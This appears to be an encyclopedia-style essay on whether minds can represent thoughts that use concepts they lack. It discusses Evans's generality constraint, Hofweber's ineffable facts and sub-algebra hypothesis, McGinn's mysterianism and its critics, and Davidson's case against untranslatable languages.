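# Can a limited mind represent the thoughts of a more capable one?

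## What it means to represent a thought, and to lack the concepts for it

To represent a thought is to have something that stands for it, such as a word, a description or a state of one's own mind. People often represent thoughts they cannot think. A patient who hears a cardiologist mention a left bundle branch block can repeat the phrase, ask how serious the condition is and pass the news on to a relative without knowing what the cardiologist believes to be wrong. A few minutes of explanation would teach the patient what the phrase means. Philosophers of mind and language have asked whether one mind could have concepts that another could never acquire, however long the explanation. They have also asked what the less capable mind gains when it has only a name, a description or a borrowed word for a thought that uses such concepts.

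### Content, concepts and grasp

The content of a thought or sentence is what it represents as being the case. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" share no words but have the same content. Two people who believe that snow is white also share a content, although their brains differ. Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024) compares the mental carriers of content to words on a page or data packets in a fibre-optic cable, which are also physical things that carry meaning. Someone can have a carrier without understanding its content. For example, museums hold clay tablets in Linear A, a script of ancient Crete that nobody has deciphered.

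A concept is a reusable component of thought, such as "prime" or "debt", that lets a thinker sort cases and draw inferences. Someone who has the concept "debt" can tell a loan from a gift, and can infer from "Ann owes Ben ten pounds" that Ben may ask for the money back. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main options: mental representations, abilities and abstract objects. The definition above is compatible with all three.

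The British philosopher Gareth Evans turned this reuse into a condition on thinking, called the generality constraint. In a simple form, it says that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, a person who can think that seven is odd and that nine is a square can also think that seven is a square, and can see that this is false. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) quotes Evans's picture of the thought that a is F as the meeting point of "two series of thoughts". One series keeps the property and changes the object (a is F, b is F, c is F), and the other keeps the object and changes the property (a is F, a is G, a is H). Someone who lacks the concept "prime" cannot think that seven is prime, that eleven is prime, or anything else that uses the concept.

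Few philosophers accept the constraint without qualification. Evans himself exempted combinations that mix categories, so a person who can think "two is prime" need not be able to think "Caesar is prime". He also conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that human thinking only approximates. *The generality of particular thought* rejects the strong version and defends a weaker one. Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans's wording is a template rather than a single principle, because it leaves open how many of the recombined thoughts a thinker must be able to have, what sort of ability this is, and, importantly for borrowed words, what it takes to "entertain" a thought at all.

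To grasp a content is to be able to think it and use it in inference, not merely to refer to it. Some philosophers use the word to mean more. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, holds that a person who sees no colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. He says the same of himself and the volume of the Sun. He knows that it is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres and can calculate with the figure, but for all he grasps, the numeral could stand for a volume ten times as large. He prefers to explain grasp by conscious experience rather than by the inferences a thinker can draw. If he is right, people fail to grasp many contents that they handle competently every day. The inferential standard is more useful for thoughts that need unfamiliar concepts, since someone who hears unfamiliar words most plainly lacks the ability to draw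 inferences from them without help.

### The visitor's word and four grades of representation

In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, the philosopher Kevin Richardson (2026) imagines people who hear an angel use the word "flurg". The angels' language represents features of reality that fit none of the categories human languages use, such as object and property. The example is easy to adapt, and a less extreme version is a better starting point.

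Suppose a visitor speaks fluent English but uses one unfamiliar word. She goes through a tray of pebbles and calls some of them flurg. Her hearers can find no colour, weight, shape or origin that the flurg pebbles share and the others lack. She gives the same verdicts a week later, when the pebbles are in a different order, and she draws conclusions from the word, for instance that two flurg pebbles should not go in the same box. She is making a distinction that her hearers do not make. Her consistency is evidence that the word refers to something, but they cannot rule out that it is nonsense. For this reason, Richardson's hearers adopt the angels' word only on the condition that it refers to something.

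The hearers can represent what she thinks in four ways, each of which demands more of them than the one before.

The least demanding way to represent such a thought is to say that it exists: "She notices something about these pebbles that we do not." This takes only concepts the hearers already have, such as "notice" and "something", and involves no paradox. As Hofweber points out in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017), a person can say true things about a fact he cannot state, including that he cannot state it. But the sentence is equally true of the visitor's thought about the grey pebble and her thought about the white one, so the hearers cannot use it to tell the two apart.

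They can single out a thought with a name or a description. "The thought she had when she put the grey pebble aside" picks out one thought, which the hearers may call T. They can then ask whether T is true, whether the visitor still believes it, and whether a second visitor agrees with her. Chrisley's *Singular Terms and Reference* discusses Evans's example of a name that works this way: "Let us call whoever invented the zip 'Julius'." Anyone can now talk about Julius and wonder where he was born without knowing anything else about him. Similarly, the hearers know which thought they are talking about when they discuss T, but they have no idea what it represents as being the case.

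The hearers can borrow the visitor's word and make her statement themselves, saying "The grey pebble is flurg." They are then talking about the pebble rather than her thought, and they rely on her for what the word means. This reliance is called deference, which is using a word with whatever meaning it has for someone who understands it better. Ordinary speech depends on it. Shea cites the philosopher Tyler Burge's case of a person who thinks arthritis can occur in the muscles. The person's concept still refers to an inflammation of the joints, so the belief is a mistake about arthritis rather than a correct belief about some other illness. But Burge's patient understands a good part of the word, since he knows that arthritis is a disease and that doctors treat it. For the hearers, "flurg" is close to a pure placeholder, a word that stands for a concept its user does not grasp. If they trust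 the visitor, they may know that "the grey pebble is flurg" is true without knowing what about the pebble makes it true.

Grasp is the most demanding of the four. A hearer who grasped the visitor's thought could judge whether a pebble she had never seen was flurg, and work out where to store it.

Richardson uses two kinds of understanding to describe the step from borrowing a word to grasping its meaning. A listener understands an utterance indirectly by knowing that it has a certain meaning, and directly by entertaining that meaning on hearing it. Richardson concludes that humans could understand an alien language indirectly but probably not directly.

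Whether the hearers have the concept behind a borrowed word depends on how we read the generality constraint. They can recombine the word in sentences such as "the white pebble is flurg", "no pebble is flurg" and "if this one is flurg, so is that one". If "this one" is the white pebble, they can infer from the first and third sentences that another pebble is flurg too. On a loose reading of "entertain", they meet the constraint and therefore have the concept. But Clapp and Duhau report that, for Evans, a person entertains a thought only if he knows what it would be for the thought to be true. The hearers do not know this about any of their sentences, so on Evans's reading they are only rearranging words. The loose reading makes concepts very easy to acquire, because a single conversation with the visitor would be enough.

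### Practical limits and in-principle limits

Some thoughts are out of reach merely because they are too long. Hofweber gives the example of the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are some 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. A person who had stated one every second since the Big Bang would have stated about 4 × 10¹⁷ of them. No human will ever think or state the whole fact, but it requires no concept that people lack, because it is a long series of statements joined by "and", each giving the distance between two particular grains, which anyone can state.

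Hofweber calls a fact of this sort "de facto ineffable" because the obstacle is a practical limit, which more time, memory or outside help would remove. He calls a fact "completely ineffable" when the obstacle is an in-principle limit, which these would not remove. To apply the distinction, one has to decide what to hold constant. Hofweber holds the basic make-up of the human mind constant and lets everything else vary, including a person's lifespan and place in the universe. He admits that one could draw the line elsewhere and get a different but legitimate notion of the ineffable.

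The visitor's case fits either description so far, because a few failed lessons would not show whether the hearers could ever learn the distinction. Perhaps a year of practice with the pebbles would teach them to see what she sees, as practice teaches a wine taster to tell apart two wines that once seemed identical, in which case their limit was practical. Or perhaps the distinction requires a kind of mind they do not have, and no amount of practice would be enough.

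An ineffable fact, in the strict sense, is one that a given kind of mind cannot, in principle, express in thought or language. Ineffability is relative to the mind, so the fact that Greece has had an economic crisis is ineffable for a squirrel but not for a human. Whether any facts are ineffable for humans in the same way is disputed. Hofweber narrows the notion in two further ways. First, it concerns only the kind of representation found in thoughts and sentences, so an event can be ineffable even if a photograph represents it in some way. Second, it leaves aside differences of perspective. If the content of one person's thought "I am hungry now" were available only to that person at that moment, there would be many contents that each person could not express, but this would result from how finely contents had been divided, not from a weakness in anyone's mind.

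People easily confuse the ineffable with the unknowable. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, an Oxford University Press blog post that sets out Hofweber's view, gives the example of whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even. Nobody will ever find out, but everybody can think that the number was odd, so the fact is unknowable without being ineffable. According to the post, to know that mercury is toxic, a person must be able to represent mercury as toxic and have good enough reasons to hold that the representation is correct. Someone who lacks only the reasons is ignorant in the regular way and can still ask whether mercury is toxic, whereas someone who lacks the representation is in "deep ignorance" and cannot ask the question.

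A fact can also be incomprehensible without being ineffable. Humans may be unable to understand why anything exists, but they can easily state that something does. Hofweber treats ineffability purely as a matter of what a mind can represent, not what it can discover or explain.

### Missing objects, properties and structures

A mind that cannot represent a fact must lack something the representation needs. Hofweber considers what could be missing for the simplest kind of sentence, one that ascribes a property to an object, such as "Socrates is wise". The mind might be unable to refer to the object, to represent the property, or to form any representation with the structure the fact requires.

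He proposes an incommunicability test for whether such a gap is a limit in principle. In the test, a being that can represent the fact and has mastered its hearers' language tries as hard as it can to tell them the fact. The fact is beyond the hearers in principle if the being still cannot communicate it, but not if they can grasp it with this help.

A mind that cannot think about certain objects on its own can do so with help. Suppose humans can think about a particular thing only if they have some causal connection to it. They could not then think about an individual star so distant that no signal from it had ever reached them. But a being without this restriction could tell them its name for the star, and they could use that name much as people now use "Socrates", which has reached them through a long chain of speakers.

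Hofweber leaves open whether a helper can supply terms for missing properties. He imagines aliens who lend human beings the predicate "is wallereanesfsa", and he allows that this might be enough to represent the property even if it is not enough to understand what is being represented. He does not let a helper supply names for whole facts or propositions, because people could then claim to have expressed any truth by calling the named proposition true.

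Hofweber expects the limits that matter to lie in the structure of a mind's representations. Some sentences do more than ascribe a property to an object. "The road is wet because it rained" joins two sentences with "because", and it is hard to see how a simple subject–predicate sentence could represent the same fact. A mind that had no such connective, and no means of forming one, could not represent explanations, however many objects and properties it could name. Human minds might likewise lack the structures needed to represent some facts.

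Suppose the visitor's word "flurg" joined sentences instead of describing pebbles. She says, "The kettle is on flurg the door is open," and denies that she means "and", "because", "unless" or anything one could build from them. Her hearers would at least recognise "flurg" as a connective by its position. If they heard the angels' word in Richardson's original case, they might not even know what kind of word it was.

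Hofweber holds that no helper could communicate a fact whose structure was out of reach in this way. When "flurg" describes pebbles, the result of the test depends on what counts as communicating. The visitor can teach her hearers in a few seconds to say "the grey pebble is flurg". If communicating her thought only requires that they can now state it, she has succeeded, and the thought was never ineffable for them. If they must also grasp it, she may fail however long she stays.

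## Arguments that some thoughts lie beyond human minds

Nobody can give an example of a fact that humans cannot state, because giving the example would mean stating it. There could still be good arguments that such facts exist. We know that at least two Londoners have the same number of hairs on their heads, without finding them, because London has more people than anyone has hairs. The arguments for such facts are also indirect, though most are much less conclusive. They start from the make-up of the human mind, the limits of simpler animals, the number of facts there are, and the lack of any obvious reason why human thought should fit the world exactly.

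### Built-in limits

Human minds evolved among medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some edible and some dangerous. Much of reality, such as the world of subatomic particles, is not like that. Hofweber thinks we should therefore expect minds like ours to be unsuited to representing some of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn have each argued for limits of this kind, and their critics call them "new mysterians".

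Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve, and mysteries, which human biology prevents them from ever solving. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, gives the mechanism of heredity as an example of a problem, since nobody understood it until Crick and Watson's work on DNA. Chomsky expects mysteries because of his theory of language. He holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which lets them pick up some possible languages easily and puts others out of their reach. He thinks humans also have an inborn "science-forming faculty", which gives them access to some possible theories and not others. Alien scientists with a different faculty might find theories that no human could.

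Fodor calls a mind "epistemically bounded" if its organisation prevents it from having certain significant beliefs. He argues that every mind is bounded, because only a thing with some structure of its own can learn, and any structure favours some beliefs over others. A brick has no such structure, but it has no beliefs either. Vlerick sets out the argument in steps, which in simplified form are:

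1. The human mind has a structure of its own.
2. Any such structure restricts the thoughts a mind can have.
3. A mind whose thoughts are restricted is closed to some significant truths about the world.
4. So the human mind is closed to some significant truths about the world.

Vlerick accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. He imagines two creatures that represent points in space. One gives a point's position as two numbers, measured along two axes. The other divides space into squares, picks the square that contains the point, divides that square into smaller ones, and repeats the process. The second creature might be unable to use the first one's method, but it can locate the same points just as precisely. Similarly, a bat locates a fly by echoes and a frog locates it by sight. A limit on how a mind represents things therefore does not necessarily limit which things it can represent.

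Vlerick's example works because the two methods are equally powerful. If the second creature could divide its squares only three times, it could not tell apart two points in the same small square, and the first creature would know truths that the second could not represent. Human minds might be like either version of the second creature. We cannot tell which just from knowing that they have a structure, so the third step does not follow from the second. Vlerick claims only this, and he accepts that some aspects of the world may be beyond us.

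### McGinn on consciousness

Unlike Chomsky and Fodor, McGinn claims in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) to identify a particular truth that humans cannot grasp. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Closure depends on the kind of mind. For example, armadillos are closed to elementary arithmetic, but humans are not. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains how brains produce consciousness, and argues that humans cannot form the concept of P.

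One way would be introspection, but a person who attends to a pain learns what the pain is like, not how it depends on her brain. Another would be to study the brain. The senses present it as an object in space, with a shape, a texture and moving parts, and McGinn thinks that no spatial property could explain why there is any experience at all. Scientists also form concepts of things they cannot perceive, such as molecules, but they do so to explain what they have observed. McGinn argues that explaining physical observations of the brain never requires mentioning consciousness, and so never requires mentioning P.

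McGinn also argues from the example of bats, which find their way by echolocation. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain the bat's experience as well as ours, and to understand the theory we would have to grasp what the bat's experience is like. He holds that people can form concepts only of kinds of experience they have themselves, so he concludes that they could not understand such a theory.

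McGinn explains why people can nevertheless ask how brains produce consciousness. He describes a mind like the one David Hume thought humans had, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could not form the concept of an atom. It might notice that water turns to ice and wonder why, but it could never find out, because the answer involves things too small to perceive. McGinn thinks humans are in the same position with consciousness.

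Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. Humans are representationally closed to a property if they could never produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never find it intuitive. Finding a theory intuitive is separate from being able to produce a true one. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is intuitive but false. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition of two locations, which hardly anybody finds intuitive, yet physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, such as his remark that the head "spins" when we think about consciousness, shows at most that we are psychologically closed to the answer.

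In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) illustrate the distinction with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one as people picture a cube, but mathematicians can work out its properties. Each corner of a tesseract corresponds to a list of four digits, each 0 or 1, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Someone who can reason about tesseracts in this way grasps the concept in the sense that matters here, even if she can't picture one.

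This is a good reply to anyone who argues from bewilderment alone, but it misses much of McGinn's 1989 argument, which is about how people acquire concepts. McGinn says that if God gave us P "on a plate", we would no longer find the link between brain and mind mysterious, but he thinks we cannot form the concept we need to find that answer ourselves.

The argument about concepts also has problems. McGinn considers introspection and the study of the brain separately, but researchers can combine them. They can ask people what they experience while recording their brain activity, then look for something that explains why the two go together. These data include reports of conscious experience, so McGinn would need another reason to think that nobody could reach P from them. He also accepts that people seem to form mathematical concepts without relying on perception or introspection. He uses this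 to describe a very different mind, perhaps God's, that could solve the problem. But humans do mathematics too, so they have at least one way of forming concepts that his argument does not cover. He would have to show that they could never think about brains and experiences in a similar way.

Another objection, from Erhan Demircioglu, is that McGinn's reasons for thinking we are closed to the solution conflict with his claim that a natural solution exists. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, defends McGinn and finds no contradiction. Işıkgil seems to be right. A detective can have good reason to believe that somebody opened a safe without knowing who did. Similarly, McGinn can have good reason to believe that something in the brain explains consciousness without having a concept of what it is.

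McGinn's use of the letter "P" shows that his closure limits what people can grasp rather than what they can refer to. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, says that people can refer to a bat's experience, which is in their surroundings, although they lack the concept of it. So even if his argument succeeded, facts about P might not be ineffable in Hofweber's sense. A being that understood P could give us a predicate for it, and we might then be able to state those facts without grasping them.

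### Minds with tools

Vlerick's other objection is that the mysterians consider the mind without the tools people use to think. A limit in principle must hold even with outside help, so a fact about the unaided brain cannot establish one by itself. When McGinn compares our intellectual abilities with our physical ones and remarks that humans cannot fly, Vlerick answers that they fly in aeroplanes. A ten-year-old with a pencil and paper can do sums that most adults could not do in their heads. Boudry and colleagues add the examples of instruments that turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into something people can see or hear, and computer models of the climate, which no scientist could run in her head. They also count other people as a kind of tool. Physicists as a group understand every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist does.

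The mysterian can answer that tools only give us more of the abilities we already have. McGinn says that even descendants with far larger frontal lobes could not explain consciousness if they still formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A faster computer would not help them either. Vlerick replies that tools can change how people reason as well as how much they can reason. Kant argued that human beings could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. If that limit applied even to people using tools, nobody could have thought of the theory of relativity, but Einstein did, using mathematics that earlier generations had developed.

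Tools do not always provide a concept, however. Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who calls things red when his wife does. With her help he can sort red objects from others, but Vlerick does not accept that he has acquired a new concept. The mathematician who counts the edges of a tesseract has gained much more, because she can apply the idea to new cases and draw conclusions by herself. Evidence that tools let people detect or predict something is therefore weaker than evidence that tools let them grasp it. Einstein's use of mathematics is more like the mathematician's case, and it is a better reply to McGinn than the colour-blind man's.

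Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on the mysterians. People can combine tools without any obvious limit, so anyone who says a question is a mystery should show that no possible combination would bring us closer to an answer. Nobody can list all the tools that people might invent, so nobody could show this, or show that some future combination would be enough for every question. Vlerick and Boudry concede that they have not shown that human minds are open to everything, only that McGinn has not shown that human minds are closed.

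Boudry and colleagues also think that a limit would more likely slow science down than stop it abruptly, with each discovery harder and more expensive than the last. If more money, time or people would still produce discoveries, the slowdown would be a practical limit and would not show that any fact was ineffable.

### The honeybee and the Greek economy

Hofweber's second argument begins with other animals. A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but it could never represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, uses a squirrel outside his office window, which cannot represent the fact that social media are central to present-day marketing. The argument has four steps:

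1. For every simpler creature we know of, there are facts that it cannot represent and we can.
2. There could be creatures that stand to us as we stand to the honeybee.
3. Such creatures could point to facts that they could represent and we could not.
4. Those facts obtain whether or not the creatures exist, so there are facts that we cannot represent.

Hofweber takes the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who also imagined people whose minds never developed beyond the age of nine. The third step needs the most support. We can easily imagine beings that think faster, remember more and make fewer mistakes than we do, but they need not be able to state anything that we could not state with more time. If we imagine that they have thoughts of a kind we could never have, we are assuming that such thoughts exist, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Donald Davidson would add that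 we need a reason to count the sounds they make as statements.

Hofweber compares humans with squirrels and other animals, which does not require imagining anyone in detail. Each kind of animal can represent only part of what there is, and none could give an example of a fact it cannot represent. Humans can represent more than other animals can, but we would be remarkably lucky to be able to represent everything. This version of the argument makes human limits likely rather than certain, and its strength depends on how similar we are to other animals.

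One objection to comparing ourselves with bees is that bees may have no concepts. A bee might carry information about the direction of a flower without having any thought that is true or false, much as the rings in a tree trunk carry information about past summers. In that case the bee would have no concepts at all, rather than fewer than we have. Hofweber replies that this changes little, because there may be contents we cannot represent in thought, just as there is information a bee cannot carry. He argues that we should still picture ourselves at some point on a scale with the bee below us.

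If bees have no concepts, they might differ from humans in kind, as a traffic light differs from a pedestrian who writes letters. The traffic light can give only three messages, while the pedestrian can combine words into new messages, introduce new words and describe the traffic light itself. Having concepts might then be a threshold, and a creature that had crossed it could acquire any concept there is. In that case, we could infer nothing from the limits of bees about the limits of creatures that have concepts.

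McGinn denies that a rational creature can always acquire every concept it lacks. He thinks, for example, that people born blind cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red, and that humans cannot grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. But both examples involve concepts of experiences, and a limit there would not show that we also lack concepts for explaining the physical world.

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel have criticised McGinn's own version of the argument from animals. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* defends it by separating linguistic from non-linguistic closure, and *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* also replies to Kriegel. Both papers defend the possibility that humans are cognitively closed to some things, which the analogy supports even if bees have no concepts. To show that such closure is probable, we would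 want an example of an animal that clearly has concepts and can combine them freely but still cannot acquire some of ours.

### Counting facts and sentences

Hofweber's third argument, the cardinality argument, is mathematical. Cardinality is the size of a set, and some infinite sets are larger than others. A set is countable if its members can be listed so that each one appears after a finite number of steps.

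Sentences are countable. Suppose a language uses 100 characters. There are 100ⁿ strings of *n* characters, which is a finite number for each length. We can list the strings of one character in alphabetical order, then those of two characters, and so on. Every sentence has a finite length, so it has a place on the list.

Real numbers, which include every number with an infinite decimal expansion, are not countable. Suppose someone claims to have listed all the real numbers between 0 and 1. We can construct a number she has missed. Its first digit after the decimal point is 5, unless the first number on her list has a 5 in that place, in which case it is 6. Its second digit follows the same rule for the second number on the list, and so on forever. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one place. The same construction works for any other list, so no list can contain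 all the real numbers.

For every real number *r*, there is the fact that *r* is a real number, and different numbers give different facts. So there are uncountably many such facts, but there are only countably many sentences. If each sentence states one fact, almost all of these facts have no sentence that states them.

One sentence can state different facts on different occasions, as "I'll have another one of those" does in a bakery and in a bar. Hofweber doubts that this helps with the real numbers, because nobody can point at one as they can at a cake. He adds that the argument does not depend on the real numbers in particular. However many facts people can state, some set S has more members. For each member *a* of S, there is the fact that *a* is a member of S, so most of these facts must be ineffable.

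The argument shows that there are more facts than sentences, but not that people lack any concept. To think that *r* is a real number, a person needs the concept "real number", which she may already have, and a way of referring to *r*. For most real numbers, only the way of referring is missing. Likewise, each fact about S involves the ordinary notion of membership, and the only obstacle to thinking it is that *a* has no name.

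Hofweber does not count this sort of obstacle. As with the distant star, a helper who could refer to *r* could tell us the name it uses, and we could then say that *r* is a real number. The helper could not name all the real numbers in one finite vocabulary, but it could name any particular one. The simple cardinality argument depends on objects that are out of reach, but Hofweber says that his arguments, on the face of it, do not.

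A defender of the argument could try counting properties instead. There are uncountably many sets of whole numbers, and for each set there is the property of belonging to it. But if a helper gave us a name for a set, we could also express that property with the predicate "belongs to that set". Although there are infinitely many facts about these sets, they have little in common with the visitor's thoughts about pebbles and are more like facts about the distances between all the grains of sand on Earth. Counting numbers or sets also has no bearing on the missing structures that worry Hofweber most.

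### Why thought should match the world

Hofweber's fourth argument is that if no fact is ineffable, we need to explain why humans can represent every fact. What the facts are seems to be independent of what humans can represent, and when two independent things fit each other exactly, we normally look for a reason. If we cannot find one, we should doubt that they fit.

Hofweber considers two reasons to think that human minds can represent all of reality. The first is that the world might shape our minds. People who consistently misjudged the positions of trees and rivers would not have lasted long, which could explain why many of our thoughts are accurate, but not why they would leave nothing out. The second is that reality might depend on our ways of representing it, in which case we could expect to be able to represent all of it. Philosophers call views of this kind idealism. Hofweber sees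 good reason to reject the version that would support this conclusion, since electrons existed before humans did and would have existed without them.

Evolution can explain a partial match between thought and the world much more easily than a complete one. Steven Pinker, whose view Boudry and colleagues describe, points out that it would have been wasteful for natural selection to produce brains able to understand the universe at large when our ancestors had no need to. Boudry and colleagues also quote a more optimistic philosopher, Nicholas Rescher, who claims that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be an intelligible one. But creatures can survive in a world if they understand the parts of it that affect their survival.

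The tools that Boudry and colleagues describe suggest a better explanation for the match between thought and the world. When people meet something they cannot describe with the concepts that evolution gave them, they can introduce a word, build an instrument or develop a new branch of mathematics. If they could keep doing this without limit, the match would not be a coincidence, because they would have created it step by step.

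Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives a reason to doubt that cognitive tools can overcome the limits of human minds. He describes human language as perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" humanity has developed, but considers it "horribly limited". He also asks whether mathematics is deeply limited too, since people ultimately formulate it in human language. If it is, mathematics, which the replies to McGinn mainly rely on, has the same limits as the minds it is supposed to extend.

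Mathematics may not inherit the limits of language in this way. Mathematicians write finite strings of symbols, so the cardinality argument applies to their work, but it did not show that any concept was missing. Mathematicians have also repeatedly added ideas that everyday speech did not contain, including the tesseract and curved space-time. Wolpert's question is harder to dismiss when it concerns grammar, because all mathematical notation may share some basic structure with ordinary language, and new vocabulary would not remove a limit that came from that structure. Nobody has yet identified such a limit.

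Hofweber's demand for an explanation is therefore a reason for doubt rather than a proof. It also assumes that facts form a domain independent of us, which Hofweber questions later in the same paper.

### Why nobody seems to run into the ineffable

If there are many ineffable facts, it is strange that people never seem to come across one. Hofweber imagines opening a door, seeing something that no concept fits, and being able to say only "wow". He also imagines scientists regularly finding that the next answer is beyond human thought. Neither seems to happen. Some philosophers, including Kant, hold that people can perceive only what they can bring under concepts. That would explain why the scene behind the door never occurs, but not why scientists don't run into such limits in their theories.

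Some limits would be easier to notice. Hofweber describes a creature that can think only about things whose English names begin with *b*. It would constantly see things it had no concept of, and it would ask questions whose answers it could not state. If human beings have limits, they must be arranged in a way that does not leave such obvious gaps.

His explanation, the sub-algebra hypothesis, comes from arithmetic. A set of numbers is closed under an operation if applying it to members of the set always gives a member of the set. The integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …) are closed under addition, subtraction and multiplication. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …) are not closed under subtraction, because 4 − 7 is −3.

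Suppose that some thinkers have concepts only for the integers and for addition, subtraction and multiplication. They can answer every question like "What is 7 − 8?" that they can ask. However long they calculate, they will never arrive at ½, because they have no concept of division and their three operations on integers always produce integers. There are infinitely many fractions between any two integers, but these thinkers have no reason to suspect that there are any. By contrast, thinkers who had only the natural numbers and subtraction would discover that something was missing as soon as they asked what 4 − 7 was.

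If the first group somehow acquired the number ½, they could add it to their integers to get 1½ and 2½, and multiply it by itself to get ¼. But they would still never reach ⅓, because their operations would give them only fractions whose denominators are powers of two. This larger system would also be closed, and it would again seem complete to them.

Hofweber suggests that human thought is closed under relations such as causing and explaining. If we can represent an event, we can represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can represent its explanation. The facts we can represent would then be a sub-algebra of all the facts, just as the integers are a sub-algebra of the fractions. There are exceptions, such as the question of what all the ineffable facts are, which we can ask but whose answer we cannot state. With ordinary questions, however, we would never notice that anything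 was missing. Hofweber adds that a closed system is stable, because a creature that can state the answers to its own questions has little need to develop new ways of representing the world.

The hypothesis supports modesty only about some questions. Hofweber distinguishes local questions, such as why a car will not start or what killed the dinosaurs, from global questions about reality as a whole, such as whether everything is material or whether everything exists in space and time. Ineffable facts make no difference to local questions, since we can represent the causes and explanations we are looking for, but they do matter for global questions. The thinkers with only integers would wrongly find it obvious that everything is an integer, and people who find it obvious that everything is material might be making the same mistake. Hofweber does not conclude that we should stop asking global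 questions, but he thinks we should trust our answers to them less than our answers in ordinary science, though he leaves open how much less.

Hofweber thinks that we have reasons to believe in ineffable facts, so he denies that they are merely a sceptical worry. By contrast, we can ignore the possibility that invisible people are standing in a room where everyone seems to be sitting down, because we have no reason to believe it. His reasons have to come from the arguments above, because the sub-algebra hypothesis does not supply any. It predicts that people will not notice ineffable facts, but they would also notice none if none existed.

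The sum of two integers is always an integer, but two numbers that are not integers can also add up to an integer, as when ½ and ½ make 1. If causes combine to produce an effect the way numbers combine in a sum, an event that people can represent might have causes that they cannot. In his treatment of local questions, Hofweber rules this out by assuming that anyone who can represent an event can represent its cause. In support, he observes that when people ask for a cause, they can generally at least state the answer. But people can only consider the answers they can state, and they might accept the best of these without noticing that it was wrong or incomplete.

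McGinn's account of consciousness describes a failure of this kind, except that people do notice it. He thinks humans can ask how the brain produces experience but cannot answer the question. If he is right, human thought is not closed under explanation. Humans should then be modest about at least one part of science, which concerns one kind of object, whereas Hofweber reserves such modesty for questions about reality as a whole.

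## Arguments that every thought can be translated or learned

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the view that two groups might have concepts so different that neither could express the other's beliefs. He points out that writers who hold this view explain their examples in ordinary modern prose. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that English and Hopi could not be calibrated against each other, but he explained in English what various Hopi sentences meant. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists with different theories "live in different worlds", but he described the older worlds in present-day language. The thoughts in these examples are unfamiliar but translatable. Davidson argues that we could never have good reason to call a language wholly untranslatable.

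### How an interpreter gets started

Davidson's argument depends on his account of radical interpretation, which is the task of understanding a speaker whose language nobody has translated. The interpreter faces a circle. A man who utters the same sentence whenever he looks at a clear sky might mean that the sky is blue or that the gods are pleased. She cannot tell which unless she knows something about his beliefs, and she cannot find out much about his beliefs until she understands what he says. Davidson's way out has four steps:

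1. The interpreter observes which sentences the man accepts as true, and in what circumstances. She can often tell that he accepts a sentence before she knows what it means.
2. She assumes that he is right about most things. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.
3. She matches each sentence with a condition that, in her own opinion, holds when he accepts it. If he accepts "ketu mara" when it is raining and not otherwise, she guesses that it means that it is raining.
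4. She adjusts her guesses to keep the whole translation simple, and allows for mistakes she can explain. If he accepts "ketu mara" while a gardener is spraying the window, she concludes that the spray has fooled him.

She ends up with a translation of his sentences and an account of his beliefs, and she has to work out both together.

People do the same thing on a smaller scale with their friends. Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with a tall mast and a shorter one behind it, but the shorter mast stands in a different place on each. If a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the mast's position. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently.

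Davidson thinks the interpreter has no alternative to charity. She has no basis for saying that the speaker is mistaken about anything until she has matched most of the sentences he accepts with sentences she accepts herself.

### Total failure of translation

Translation between two languages would fail totally if no significant range of sentences in one could be translated into the other. Davidson considers a quick argument against this possibility, which is that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He accepts the conclusion but thinks it needs more support, because otherwise he would simply be defining a language as something we can translate.

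The link between speech and belief gives some support to the claim that every thought can be translated. A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing exactly that. It is hard to see how we could attribute such a specific belief to him if we could not translate anything he said.

Davidson questions whether a go-between could help us identify an untranslatable language. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

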